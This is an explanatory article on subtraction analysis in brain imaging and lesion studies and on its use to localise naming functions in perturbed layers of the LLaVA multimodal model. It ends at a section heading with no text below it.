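# Subtraction analysis of perturbed transformer layers: using a brain-imaging method to localise functions in language models

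## Brain regions, transformer layers and naming errors: the background

Subtraction analysis is a method for locating functions within a system. A researcher measures the system under two conditions, calculates the difference at every location, and identifies where that difference is larger than chance would produce. The method comes from brain imaging, but researchers have now applied it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which process text through a stack of layers. They perturb one layer at a time by deliberately altering its numbers, then examine the model's mistakes. If perturbing some layers produces more errors of one kind than of another, those layers may be specialised.

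In *Perturbation-based Regional Interpretability through Subtraction Mapping (PRISM)* (August 2026), Guan and colleagues at the University of South Carolina studied this question using a model that can name pictures. They subtracted one type of naming error from another at each layer and tested where the difference was reliable.

### What brain scans and brain damage reveal

Positron emission tomography (PET) follows a radioactive tracer through the body. *Mapping dynamics in neuronal activation and molecular connectivity with functional PET* explains that the scanner measures blood flow with labelled water and the tissue's glucose use with a labelled sugar. One reading takes minutes. The review *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability* describes the usual procedure, in which researchers take one reading during a control task and another during the task of interest,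 then subtract the first from the second.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no tracer. It detects the oxygen level of the blood, because haemoglobin without oxygen distorts the magnetic field around it and weakens the signal. According to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026), when neurons become active, oxygen consumption in the area rises by 10–15%, and blood flow then rises by 30–50%. The blood there ends up with more oxygen than before, so the signal increases. The change is usually below 1% of the baseline signal and peaks four to six seconds after the neurons become active.

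Neither scanner resolves single cells. The image is made up of voxels, small cubes of tissue that can each represent a million or so brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* An fMRI analysis usually fits a statistical model to each voxel separately, so a coloured map of the brain results from tens of thousands of tests. A layer map has the same form but is much smaller, with a few dozen layers in a row instead of a volume of voxels.

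Inferring neural activity from changes in the blood is less reliable than it appears from fMRI maps. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) measured oxygen consumption alongside the ordinary fMRI signal in 40 people during mental arithmetic, a memory task and control conditions. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction.

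Even a perfect measure of activity would identify only the regions that take part in a function, whereas lesions (damage to the brain, for instance from a stroke) can identify regions that the function depends on. Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023), in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, call this weakness of imaging the "causality gap". They claim only that if a lesion in a region impairs memory, damage there is enough to impair memory. This doesn't mean that memory fails only when that region fails. Lesions outside the hippocampus, the structure most closely tied to memory, can also cause amnesia.

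Lesion evidence can also point to the wrong place. Nineteenth-century case studies tied speech production to Broca's area, a patch of the left frontal lobe. *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome* (Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues, 2021) challenged this. Among 134 stroke patients with fairly contained damage to the left frontal lobe, damage to Broca's area itself made no difference to how well they spoke in the long run, but damage to the nearby white matter did (summarised in *Reply*, Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues, 2021). A stroke can easily destroy both, so it is hard to tell from a few patients which one mattered.

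A researcher working on a language model, by contrast, can alter exactly one layer and leave the rest unchanged. The layer study draws on both traditions. It takes its subtraction method from imaging, but it subtracts errors measured after a perturbation, so its evidence is closer in kind to lesion evidence than to a scan.

### How a transformer produces a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the model's layers. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) calls these vectors hidden representations and describes them as the way layers communicate.

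Each layer has two main parts. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. For each position, it computes how relevant the earlier positions are and forms a weighted mixture of what they contain. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately.

Neither block replaces the vector that comes in. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. For one token, let x₀ be the vector that enters the first layer, and let aₖ and mₖ be the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer k. Then

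xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

and after 40 layers

x₄₀ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₄₀ + m₄₀).

The model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The final vector is a sum of what each part of the model has added. *Logit Prisms* uses this to split the model's output into contributions from those parts, which works as long as the non-linear steps are treated as constants.

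The formula makes layers look more independent than they are. Layer 20 computes its addition from a total that already includes what layers 1 to 19 added. Perturbing layer 5 therefore changes both what layer 5 adds and the input to all 35 layers after it. When naming fails, the fault may have arisen in layer 5 or in how a later layer processed the distorted input, and the error alone doesn't show which.

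The model in the layer study is LLaVA 1.6, which accepts pictures as well as text. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, a July paper from the same university, describe its construction. A vision encoder called CLIP turns the picture into vectors. A projection module converts these into a form that the language model can process like tokens. They then enter Vicuna-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers per token. (Some of the papers number the layers 0 to 39, others 1 to 40.)

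Yang and colleagues chose LLaVA because it was the most capable multimodal model with modifiable weights when they began. They gave it a picture with the prompt "What is shown in this image? Provide a single word answer." Unperturbed, it named 158 of 175 test pictures correctly. They perturbed only the 40 language layers and left the vision encoder unchanged, so that naming errors would not come from damage to the part that processes the image.

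### Aphasia and the naming test

Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language after brain damage. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients — and Where They Don't* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, November 2026) cites estimates that it arises in about a third of acute strokes and affects around a million people in the United States. Trouble naming things is among its most common symptoms. To say "sheep" on seeing one, a speaker must recognise the animal, retrieve its meaning, select the word and assemble the sounds. The kind of mistake a patient makes gives some indication of which step went wrong.

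The best-known theory along these lines, from the psychologist Gary Dell, has two stages. The speaker first selects a word by its meaning, then puts its sounds together. Trouble at the first stage should produce words with a related meaning, and trouble at the second should produce responses with the wrong sounds. Rival theories draw the boundary between stages differently, and Yang and colleagues note in the November paper that patients' errors have not settled where it lies.

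The standard test for collecting such errors is Moss Rehabilitation Research Institute's *Philadelphia Naming Test (PNT)*, a set of 175 pictures from 1996. The examiner scores the first complete attempt to name each picture. The table lists the error types that matter for the layer study, and most of the examples come from the institute's *Detailed Guide to Philadelphia Naming Test (PNT) Scoring*.

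| Error type | The response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | a real word close in meaning to the target | "apple" for a banana |
| Formal | a real word that resembles the target in sound only | "stop" for a ghost |
| Nonword | not a word, but similar in sound to the target | "sheeb" for a sheep |
| Mixed | a real word close in both meaning and sound | "cherries" for strawberries |
| Unrelated | a real word close in neither | "table" for a butterfly |
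| Neologism | not a word, and unlike the target in sound | roughly "muh-nawk" for a flashlight |
| No response | no attempt at a name | "I know it but I can't say it" |

The guide defines "similar in sound" broadly. A response qualifies if it shares with the target the first or last sound, the stressed vowel, any two sounds in any position, or a single sound in the same position of the same syllable. "Monster" therefore counts as a formal error for "snail". A word picked at random will sometimes meet one of these criteria, so some formal errors probably have nothing to do with sound.

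Language models add a further complication because they produce text, not sound. Yang and colleagues argue in November that LLaVA has no stage that assembles speech sounds. Its vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens is based on the frequency of letter sequences, although English spelling carries much information about pronunciation. A model's phonemic error is thus text that would sound like the target if someone read it aloud. The July paper's examples of formal errors include "Pair" for a picture of a pear, which would have been scored as correct if a patient had said it.

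Semantic errors carry over to models more naturally. When LLaVA names a picture, it tends to assign higher probabilities to words related to the correct answer than to unrelated words, so a perturbation that changes the ranking can make it produce a related word instead of the correct one.

Studies also group the error types differently, and this matters a great deal once one starts subtracting one type from another:

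- Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, pool formal and nonword errors as "phonemic" and keep neologisms apart.
- The July paper by Yang and colleagues keeps formal errors apart and pools nonwords with neologisms. Its example of a neologism, "flitterfly" for a butterfly, would be a nonword in the table above. It also counts descriptions of the picture as no response, while the test's guide has a separate code for them.
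- The November paper by Yang and colleagues separates all the types in the table. The reason is that nonwords and neologisms came from measurably different states of the model: its probabilities were spread more evenly over the vocabulary when it produced a neologism.
- In *Types of naming errors in chronic post-stroke aphasia*, a study of patients, a nonword had to preserve more than half of the target to count as phonological, and the researchers left mixed errors out altogether.

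Even illustrations of the error types are inconsistent. Fridriksson and colleagues present "ship" as a mixed error in a figure where the other responses are "goat" and "sheeb". If the target is a sheep, the official guide would class "ship" as a formal error, since the two words have no obvious connection in meaning. The meaning of "phonemic minus semantic" therefore depends on which responses a study put on each side. Below, "phonemic" covers both formal and nonword errors unless a study defines it otherwise.

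### Carrying information, being needed and being specialised

People often say that a layer "does" semantics or "handles" word forms. This can mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

Localising a function to a layer can mean that the layer carries the relevant information. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a picture shows an animal, from the layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but Fridriksson and colleagues stress that the model need not use it. For example, information that layer 3 added to the residual stream may still be present at layer 30 simply because nothing has removed it.

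To test whether a model needs a layer for naming, a researcher has to intervene, for example by perturbing the layer. If naming then collapses, the intact computation depended on that layer in some way. A null result is harder to interpret. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) discusses the principle of degeneracy, that different systems in the brain can achieve the same behaviour. A region may therefore normally contribute to a task even if losing it does little visible harm.

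On the strongest reading, the layer is specialised. This requires it to contribute more to one function than to others, even after allowing for its overall importance. A layer can be necessary for a function without being specialised for it, just as a radio needs a power cable to play music but the cable isn't specialised for music. *From Action to Cognition* makes a related point, that lesion research has mainly helped to separate the components of cognition rather than to find specialised brain areas.

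Simple subtraction can mislead when layers differ in their overall importance for naming. Suppose that perturbing layer A produces 10 semantic and 5 phonemic errors, and perturbing layer B produces 30 and 15. Semantic minus phonemic is 5 at layer A and 15 at layer B, so a map of differences would show layer B as more "semantic", even though the ratio is two to one at both layers. The larger difference reflects a larger number of errors, which may only mean that layer B is more important for naming in general.

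Many layers of LLaVA may not be very distinctive. *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (2026) tried to infer from a model's errors which perturbation had caused them. The strength of the perturbation mattered more than its location, and many layers in the middle of the stack produced nearly indistinguishable patterns of errors when perturbed at the same strength. The errors still contained some information about which layer had changed, and this information remained significant under five other ways of grouping the layers.

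## How subtraction works in brain imaging

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used the subtraction method in 1868 to measure how long a mental step takes. In the 1980s, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis adapted it to find where in the brain such a step occurs. In both versions, researchers take a measurement during a task, add a step to the task, measure again and attribute the difference to the added step. That attribution is the method's weak point, and much of the later work on experimental design aims to make it more reliable.

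### From reaction times to a ladder of word tasks

Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, quote Donders's plan to "interpose into the process of physiological time some new components of mental action" and see how much longer the response took. A teaching slide from Hanover College describes his three kinds of trial:

- In an *a* reaction there is one stimulus and one response, such as pressing a key when a light comes on.
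- In a *b* reaction there are several stimuli, each with its own response.
- In a *c* reaction there are several stimuli, but only one of them calls for a response.

Every trial requires the person to detect something and move. A *c* reaction also requires identifying the stimulus, and a *b* reaction requires both identifying it and selecting a response. Suppose that *a* takes 200 milliseconds, *c* takes 250 and *b* takes 290. Then identification takes *c* − *a* = 50 milliseconds and selection takes *b* − *c* = 40. The figure for identification is realistic. Raichle reports in *Behind the scenes of functional brain imaging* (1998) that Donders got about 50 milliseconds when he subtracted the time people needed to respond to a light from the time they needed to respond to a light of a particular colour.

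Such an experiment does not measure identification directly. The 50-millisecond difference is the time spent on identification only if detecting the light and pressing the key take exactly as long in the harder task as in the easier one. Critics objected that the decision might affect how quickly a person presses the key.

The Washington University team replaced response times with PET images of blood flow. The radioactivity of the labelled water halves in about two minutes, so one volunteer could do several tasks in a session. The team's 1988 and 1989 studies of single words used a series of increasingly complex tasks, each serving as the control for the next.

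| Task | Control task | What the step was meant to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a mark on the screen | none | (the baseline) |
| Look at or listen to nouns | looking at the mark | processing the sight or sound of a word |
| Say each noun aloud | looking at or listening to nouns | producing speech |
| Say a verb that goes with each noun, such as "eat" for "cake" | saying the noun aloud | processing meaning and choosing an answer |

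Petersen, Fox and colleagues, in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words*, found a small number of separate active areas. Passively seeing or hearing words activated areas specific to vision or to hearing, and speaking activated motor and premotor areas. Other areas were active in tasks with what they called "semantic or attentional demands". The subtraction can't separate these two demands, because thinking of a verb for "cake" involves the word's meaning but is also harder than reading "cake" aloud.

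The team's later work made the top of the ladder harder to interpret. In *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, Raichle, Fiez and colleagues scanned people generating verbs before and after practice. According to Raichle's summary, after practice other regions replaced the ones that had been uniquely active when the task was new. The activity found by "verb minus noun" therefore has no fixed location, even with the same people and instructions. Raichle also notes that some areas active at one level of the ladder became inactive at a higher level, so the harder task removed some activity as well as adding it.

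A negative difference can come from the order of subtraction or from a real decrease in blood flow. If moving the hand raises blood flow in the motor cortex, then "rest minus movement" shows a decrease there, although nothing has fallen below its resting level. Raichle complains that researchers often present such reversed subtractions for complex tasks in a way that confuses even specialists. An example of a real decrease is that parts of the medial frontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus (the last two lie towards the back of the brain, near the midline) consistently had less blood flow when people worked on pictures than when they looked at them passively. Because both cases give a negative difference, researchers have to look at the two conditions separately to tell them apart.

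### The general linear model

Early studies subtracted one average image from another. Most later ones fit a general linear model, which describes the signal in a voxel as a weighted sum of predicted responses plus noise. For one person, one voxel and two tasks, A and B, the model is

y(t) = β₀ + β_A x_A(t) + β_B x_B(t) + ε(t).

Here y(t) is the measured signal at time t, and x_A(t) is the signal expected if the voxel responded to task A. The researcher obtains x_A(t) by blurring the times when the person did the task to match the slow response of the blood. The coefficient β_A measures how strongly the voxel follows that curve, β₀ is the baseline and ε(t) is the noise.

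The predicted curves together form the design matrix. Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025) explain that the matrix can also include button presses or heart rate, so that the model doesn't mistake their effects for those of the task. Their guide, *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, covers a technique that measures the same blood response with light. The curves for A and B have to differ enough for the model to separate them. Alternating blocks of 30 seconds work well. Short events can work too, but their timing or order must be irregular. Otherwise, the slow responses to A and B overlap into nearly the same curve.

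A contrast is a set of weights on the coefficients. For task A minus task B the weights are 0 for the baseline, 1 for A and −1 for B, which gives

d = β_A − β_B.

This is the old subtraction, but the model also provides an estimate of its error. The researcher calculates d at every voxel for every person and then tests whether it differs from zero across people:

t = mean(d) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of d across n people. Suppose that five people have contrasts of 2.1, 1.4, 0.3, 2.6 and 1.1 at some voxel. The mean is 1.5, the standard deviation is about 0.89 and t is about 3.8. With five people, a single test needs a t of at least 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this voxel would pass. If one person had a contrast of 7.5 and the rest had zero, the mean would again be 1.5, but t would be only 1. The test looks for an effect that is consistent across people,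 and a large effect in one of them isn't enough. (A whole-brain map needs a stricter threshold because it involves so many tests.) The layer map has the same structure, with seeds in place of people. A seed is the number that fixes one random draw of the noise used to perturb a layer.

The statistics don't justify the psychological interpretation. Shulman and Rothman (2019), in *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, make this visible by writing the model in terms of mental processes. In their version, the neuronal activity in voxel i during task j is

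Nᵢⱼ = b₀X₀ + Σₖ bᵢⱼₖ Xₖ,

where each Xₖ is a process such as holding sounds in memory, bᵢⱼₖ is the voxel's contribution to it, and b₀X₀ is activity that supports none of the processes. With enough tasks that use different combinations of processes, a researcher can solve for each contribution. However, this works only if the processes don't interact. A very small p-value shows that the tasks differ at that voxel, but it is no evidence that the list of processes is right or that their effects add up.

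Subtraction also discards most of the brain's activity. Shulman and Rothman estimate that baseline activity is about ten times the extra activity that researchers attribute to a task.

### Pure insertion and the 1996 critique

Donders's subtraction and the ladder of word tasks both rely on an assumption called pure insertion. Friston and Price, in *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), define it as the assumption that a researcher can insert an extra process into a task without changing the existing processes or eliciting new ones. Generating a verb might violate this assumption by changing how a person reads the noun. It might also add a process the researcher didn't intend, such as suppressing the urge to read the noun aloud.

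Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argued that pure insertion doesn't hold for how the brain carries out mental processes. They also pointed out that researchers can test it, because if it holds, process A should have the same effect whether or not process B is present. The test needs all four combinations: both processes, A alone, B alone, and neither.

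Suppose a region's signal is 100 at baseline, 104 with process A, 103 with process B and 112 with both. If the effects were additive, the signal with both would be 100 + 4 + 3 = 107, which is 5 lower than the signal in this example. The table gives the weights for four contrasts on these numbers.

| Contrast | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of A without B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
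| Effect of A with B | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 9 |
| Main effect of A (the average of the two) | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ | 6.5 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose two laboratories both want to locate process A. One compares A with the baseline and measures a difference of 4. The other includes B in both of its tasks and measures a difference of 9. Neither has made a mistake, but neither could discover from its own data why their results disagree. The interaction, 9 − 4 = 5, is what Friston and Price call "a difference in a difference".

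Friston, Price and colleagues illustrated the problem with object naming. Recognising objects activated inferotemporal regions, on the lower side of the brain. Retrieving the sound of a name did not activate these regions by itself, but it strongly changed their response to objects. In an invented example, the signal is 100 at baseline, 104 for recognising an object, 100 for retrieving a name without an object, and 109 for both. Subtraction would then show no effect of name retrieval without objects (100 − 100), but an effect of 5 with them (109 − 104).

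Price, Moore and Humphreys (1996) give an example of the four combinations in *The neural regions sustaining object recognition and naming*. People saw coloured drawings of objects or coloured nonsense shapes. In some scans they only looked, and in others they named the object or the colour of the shape. Comparing objects with shapes locates recognition, and comparing naming with looking locates what the two kinds of naming have in common.

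Friston, Price and colleagues concluded that the inferotemporal regions take part in retrieving the sounds of names. The interaction alone doesn't establish this, because people may examine an object more thoroughly when they have to name it, in which case the extra activity would still belong to recognition. The interaction does show that "recognition" in these regions differed between the viewing and naming tasks, so pure insertion fails there.

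Raichle was less worried about the assumption. He argued in 1998 that imaging resolves the old problem because researchers can see in the images whether adding a process has changed the others. This is partly true. If a motor area becomes less active when the task gets harder, a reversed subtraction will show it. But in the example above, the second laboratory sees only an increase of 9. The image doesn't show that 5 of those 9 units depend on B, and the laboratory would need the missing conditions to find that out.

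### Factorial, conjunction and parametric designs

A factorial design varies two or more things independently and measures every combination, as in the table of four conditions. Friston and Price reported in 2011 that their own unit had run almost no designs with fewer than two factors in nearly a decade. Following the psychologist Saul Sternberg, they also distinguish cognitive subtraction from process decomposition. In cognitive subtraction, researchers change the task to add a process, whereas in process decomposition they keep the task and change the stimuli or the context in several ways at once. For example, people might name things throughout while the researcher varies how common the names are and whether a picture or a written word appears. Because no process has to be added, this method does not rely on the assumption of pure insertion.

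Factorial designs still depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose neural activity is 10 at baseline, 12 with A, 13 with B and 15 with both, so the two effects add. If the scanner's signal were the square of the activity, the readings would be 100, 144, 169 and 225, and the interaction would be 225 − 169 − 144 + 100 = 12. This interaction would come entirely from the measurement. A curved response can also hide a true interaction.

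Even a genuine absence of interaction may reveal little. In *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, Henson (2011) argues that when two factors have additive effects on a composite measure (one to which several processes may contribute), this doesn't show whether there is more than one module. Separate modules should produce this pattern, but a single mechanism that adds its inputs together could produce it too.

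Researchers use conjunction designs to find activation common to several subtractions. Each pair of tasks differs in the process of interest, but the pairs otherwise have little in common. Price, Moore and Friston (1997) showed in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* that in a factorial design, a conjunction identifies activation common to the tasks, while interactions identify effects specific to one of them. In an example from Jones and colleagues, people smelled disgusting or pleasant scents in one scan and watched videos of others smelling them in another. In both cases, subtracting the pleasant condition from the disgusting one revealed activation in part of the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the brain's outer surface.

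A conjunction makes it easier to find control tasks, because a task and its control can differ in several ways as long as the process of interest is the only difference that all the pairs share. This condition can be hard to meet. If disgusting scents and disgusting videos are both more arousing than pleasant ones, the shared region may respond to arousal rather than disgust. Overlap within a voxel also doesn't prove that the same cells are involved, because each voxel contains many cells.

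In the worked example, A raises the region's signal by 4 in one context and by 9 in the other. But the kind of conjunction that Friston and Price describe requires shared activation without an interaction, so a reliable interaction of 5 would exclude this region.

Parametric designs vary how much of a process a task requires while keeping the task the same. Fan (2014), in *An information theory account of cognitive control*, describes a task in which people see one, three or five arrows and indicate which way most of them point. This takes much more work when three arrows point left and two point right than when there are three arrows and all point left. Fan estimated the amount of information to process at 0 bits for a single arrow, 2.58 bits for a two-to-one split and 4.91 bits for a three-to-two split. People took longer to respond as the estimate rose. A researcher can use these estimates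 as a predictor in the general linear model and look for voxels whose signal rises with them.

Because the whole task is present in every condition, a parametric design doesn't require researchers to imagine the task with a part removed. It does assume that the process changes only in amount and that the researcher has chosen the right curve. For example, a straight line would fit badly if a voxel responded at any difficulty above some threshold. A parametric design also doesn't rule out interactions. If the signal rose by 4 for each extra unit of A when B was absent and by 9 when B was present, a study that never varied B would find only one of these slopes. Friston and Price therefore combine the two approaches and test, for instance, whether word frequency has a stronger effect on naming than on reading.

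### Choosing what to subtract

Every design depends on its control condition. Jones and colleagues recommend matching it to the condition of interest as closely as possible. For faces minus houses, the two sets of images should have the same brightness, contrast, colours and variety. Thirty different faces should be compared with thirty different houses, because repeating five houses would add a difference in novelty. For spoken sentences, the control might be the same recordings played backwards.

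They advise against using rest as a baseline. A person lying in a scanner may be composing a shopping list or going over an argument, and the researcher cannot control which. Brain networks active at rest also overlap with those used for thinking about other people, so subtracting rest from a social task may remove some of the activity the researcher is looking for. Case Western Reserve University, reporting on its own researchers' critique of cognitive subtraction, adds that brain networks can suppress one another. A different baseline may therefore suppress different networks.

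Conditions with closely matched pictures and movements can still differ in other ways. In a go/no-go task, people press a key on most trials and hold back on the rest. Researchers often subtract brain activity on go trials from activity on no-go trials and interpret the result as the effort of holding back. Fan points out that the no-go signal is also more surprising because it is rarer. If 80% of trials are go trials, a go signal carries −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits of information and a no-go signal carries −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits. The subtraction therefore mixes the effort of holding back with a 2-bit difference in surprise. Making the two signals equally common would remove the difference in surprise, but it would also weaken the habit of pressing that makes holding back difficult.

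*Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* (Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues, 2017) gives a more careful example, with a patient known as JB. Surgeons had removed a tumour from the left side of her brain when she was 24. She spoke normally, but could hold only two or three spoken items in memory. In the scanner she saw letters and looked for ones that rhymed with "B". In the control task she compared shapes based on Korean letters. Both tasks involved looking at symbols, comparing them with a target and lifting a finger, so the subtraction removed those steps and left letter recognition as well as the processing of letter sounds.

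Broca's area was the main site of activity in the rhyming task, and the damaged region showed no remaining function. The subtraction therefore suggests that JB's preserved abilities came from a part of the brain that other people also use for rhyming, which a picture of the damage could not have shown. The evidence comes from six scans of each task in one person, so it can't show how typical she was.

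A well-matched control has a statistical cost if the aim is to compare individuals. Two similar tasks tend to produce similar scores in the same person. Subtracting one from the other removes much of the stable variation between people, while the measurement errors of both remain. If the two scores are equally variable, each has a reliability of r and they correlate at c, then the reliability of their difference is

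(r − c) / (1 − c).

With r = 0.8 and c = 0.7, the reliability falls to 0.33. Low reliability is a common problem with difference scores in psychology. Weigard and Sripada (2021), in *Task-General Efficiency of Evidence Accumulation as a Computationally Defined Neurocognitive Trait*, report that such scores rank people inconsistently across sessions. The average difference across a group can still be precise, so the problem affects maps of individual variation more than ordinary group maps.

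The same review contains a case in which subtraction would hide the main result. Stimulant medication made people gather evidence for their decisions more efficiently, and the improvement was similar whether or not the condition required them to override a habitual response. Subtracting one condition from the other would make the drug appear to have almost no effect.

### Reasoning back from activity to function

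A subtraction starts with a known task and asks which regions respond. People often want to reason in the other direction. They see activity in Broca's area, say, and infer that the person was using language. This is reverse inference, and the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined it in 2006 with Bayes' rule. If M is the mental process and B is activity in the region, then

odds of M after seeing B = odds of M beforehand × P(B | M) / P(B | not M).

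The odds are the chance that the process is occurring divided by the chance that it isn't. A subtraction study provides evidence about P(B | M), the chance of activity when the process occurs. Inferring the process from the activity also requires P(B | not M), the chance of activity when the process doesn't occur. For example, a region that responds to nearly every demanding task will respond to language too, but its activity is only weak evidence of language processing.

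Jun and Yoo (2018), in *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence*, report that Poldrack used a database of published imaging studies to find that activity in Broca's area was 2.3 times as likely in language tasks as in other tasks. Seeing this activity should therefore raise a 50% estimate that someone is using language to about 70%, and a 10% estimate to about 20%. The corresponding ratio for the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that researchers associate with reward, was 9, which would raise a 50% estimate to 90%.

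These ratios depend on which studies are in the database and how each study labels its tasks. Researchers who expect to find language in Broca's area run language studies and report on Broca's area. Even so, 2.3 is strikingly low for the region best known for language, so activity in a region can be weak evidence of a function even when that function reliably activates the region.

### Subtraction with brain lesions

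Jun and Yoo describe cognitive subtraction as manipulating the mental process and observing the brain. Other methods do the reverse. Lesion studies are one example, although a stroke causes the damage and the researcher only records its location. These studies test whether a brain area is needed for a task rather than whether it is active during it, and *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* (2014) points out that an area can be active without being needed.

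The simplest lesion map is an overlay. Researchers trace each patient's damage on a standard brain and count how many patients have damage at each voxel. On its own, this count mostly reveals where strokes tend to occur. The subtraction version compares patients who have a deficit with patients who don't:

D(v) = share of patients with the deficit who have damage at voxel v − share of patients without it who have damage at v.

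A study might compare 20 stroke patients who have trouble naming things with 20 who don't. At one voxel, 16 of the first group and 15 of the second have damage, so D is 80% − 75% = 5 percentage points. At another, the counts are 10 and 2, so D is 50% − 10% = 40 percentage points. An overlay of the impaired patients alone would highlight the first voxel, because strokes often damage it whether or not they impair naming. Subtraction highlights the second, where damage is much more common in the impaired group.

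This approach requires a cut-off between "impaired" and "unimpaired", which can be arbitrary when naming scores range from 0 to 175. Voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping uses the scores themselves. At each voxel, it divides the patients into those with damage and those without, then tests whether the two groups' average scores differ. Like an imaging analysis, it runs one test per voxel, but damage at the voxel defines the groups and behaviour is the outcome.

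Patients with large lesions are a problem for both methods. A large stroke damages many voxels and is also more likely to hit whichever region matters. Harmless voxels at the far edge of large strokes therefore become associated with the deficit. Researchers can add lesion size to the model:

scoreᵢ = β₀ + β₁ damageᵢ(v) + β₂ sizeᵢ + εᵢ.

The coefficient β₁ then compares patients whose lesions are equally large. This correction can remove a true effect when only large strokes reach a critical region, because damage to that region is then almost perfectly correlated with lesion size. Voxels that strokes rarely damage cannot be tested, since too few patients have damage there.

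The shape of lesions is harder to correct for. Most lesion studies rely on strokes, and a blocked artery damages the tissue that it supplies, whatever functions that tissue has. Suppose that naming needs two regions, R₁ and R₂, and that losing either one causes a deficit. Between them lies a region N that has nothing to do with naming. Blocking one artery damages R₁ and N, and blocking another damages R₂ and N. In a study with 10 patients of each kind and 20 patients whose strokes lie elsewhere, the results would be:

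| Region | Damage among the 20 with a deficit | Damage among the 20 without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ (needed) | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| R₂ (needed) | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| N (not needed) | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The map peaks at the one region that plays no part in naming. A larger study would find the same peak with more confidence, because the new patients' arteries would be laid out the same way.

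Mah and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, showed that this problem is serious in real data. They used scans of 581 patients with recent strokes to study which areas tend to be damaged together, and found that standard voxel-by-voxel maps would consistently misplace critical regions. The size of the displacement depends on which regions are critical, which is what a lesion study is trying to find out, so researchers can't correct an old map simply by shifting it. Methods that use the whole pattern of damage at once did better. One would expect this bias to matter in disputes like the one over Broca's area and the white matter next to it.

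Degeneracy complicates matters further. Friston and Price compare two arrangements. If a task needs both of two regions, damage to either causes a deficit. If either region can support the task, only damage to both does. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that a stroke damages each region, and suppose for simplicity that they are independent. Then

P(deficit) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) if the task needs both regions, and

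P(deficit) = p₁p₂ if either is enough.

With both chances at 0.3, the probability of a deficit is 0.51 in the first arrangement and 0.09 in the second. To distinguish them, researchers need a factorial design that includes patients with damage to each region alone and patients with damage to both. Friston and Price describe three patients who fit the second arrangement. Two could still read after damage to one of two pathways, which run through the parietal cortex and through the deeper putamen and insula. The third had damage to both pathways and could not read normally. A test that examines one voxel at a time can easily miss such pathways.

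A lesion can also disturb regions that it doesn't touch. In another patient described by Friston and Price, damage to the left putamen made the precentral cortex, an area involved in speaking, abnormally inactive during reading, though it responded normally during object naming. Its tissue was intact, but it apparently depended on input from the damaged region for reading. A deficit after damage therefore doesn't show whether the lost tissue performed the function itself or supplied something that another region needed.

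Genon and colleagues add that lesion studies are only quasi-experimental. Patients may have had cognitive problems or small, unnoticed strokes before the stroke that brought them into the study, and their brains adapt after it.

Perturbing a layer avoids several of these difficulties. The researcher can return to the intact model each time and doesn't have to rely on strokes to produce the right combination of damage. But the perturbation still affects later layers, and other layers may be able to do the same work. The method subtracts one kind of error from another, whereas a lesion overlay compares two groups of patients. The nearest equivalent in patients is comparing two deficits to look for a double dissociation, where damage in one place impairs function A more than B and damage in another place does the reverse.

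| | Imaging subtraction | Lesion subtraction | Layer perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The task, which the researcher chooses | Part of the brain, usually through a stroke | One layer's numbers, which the researcher alters |
| What researchers measure | The blood signal at every voxel | Behaviour, together with the location of the damage | The model's naming errors after each perturbation |
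| What they subtract | The signal in the control task from the signal in the task of interest | The share of unimpaired patients with damage at a voxel from the share of impaired patients with damage there, or one group's average score from another's | One type of error from another at every layer |
| What they may infer | The region's activity differs between the tasks | Performance depended on the region, or on something that strokes tend to damage along with it | Changing this layer shifts the balance of errors, either directly or through later layers |

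## Subtracting activations inside a language model

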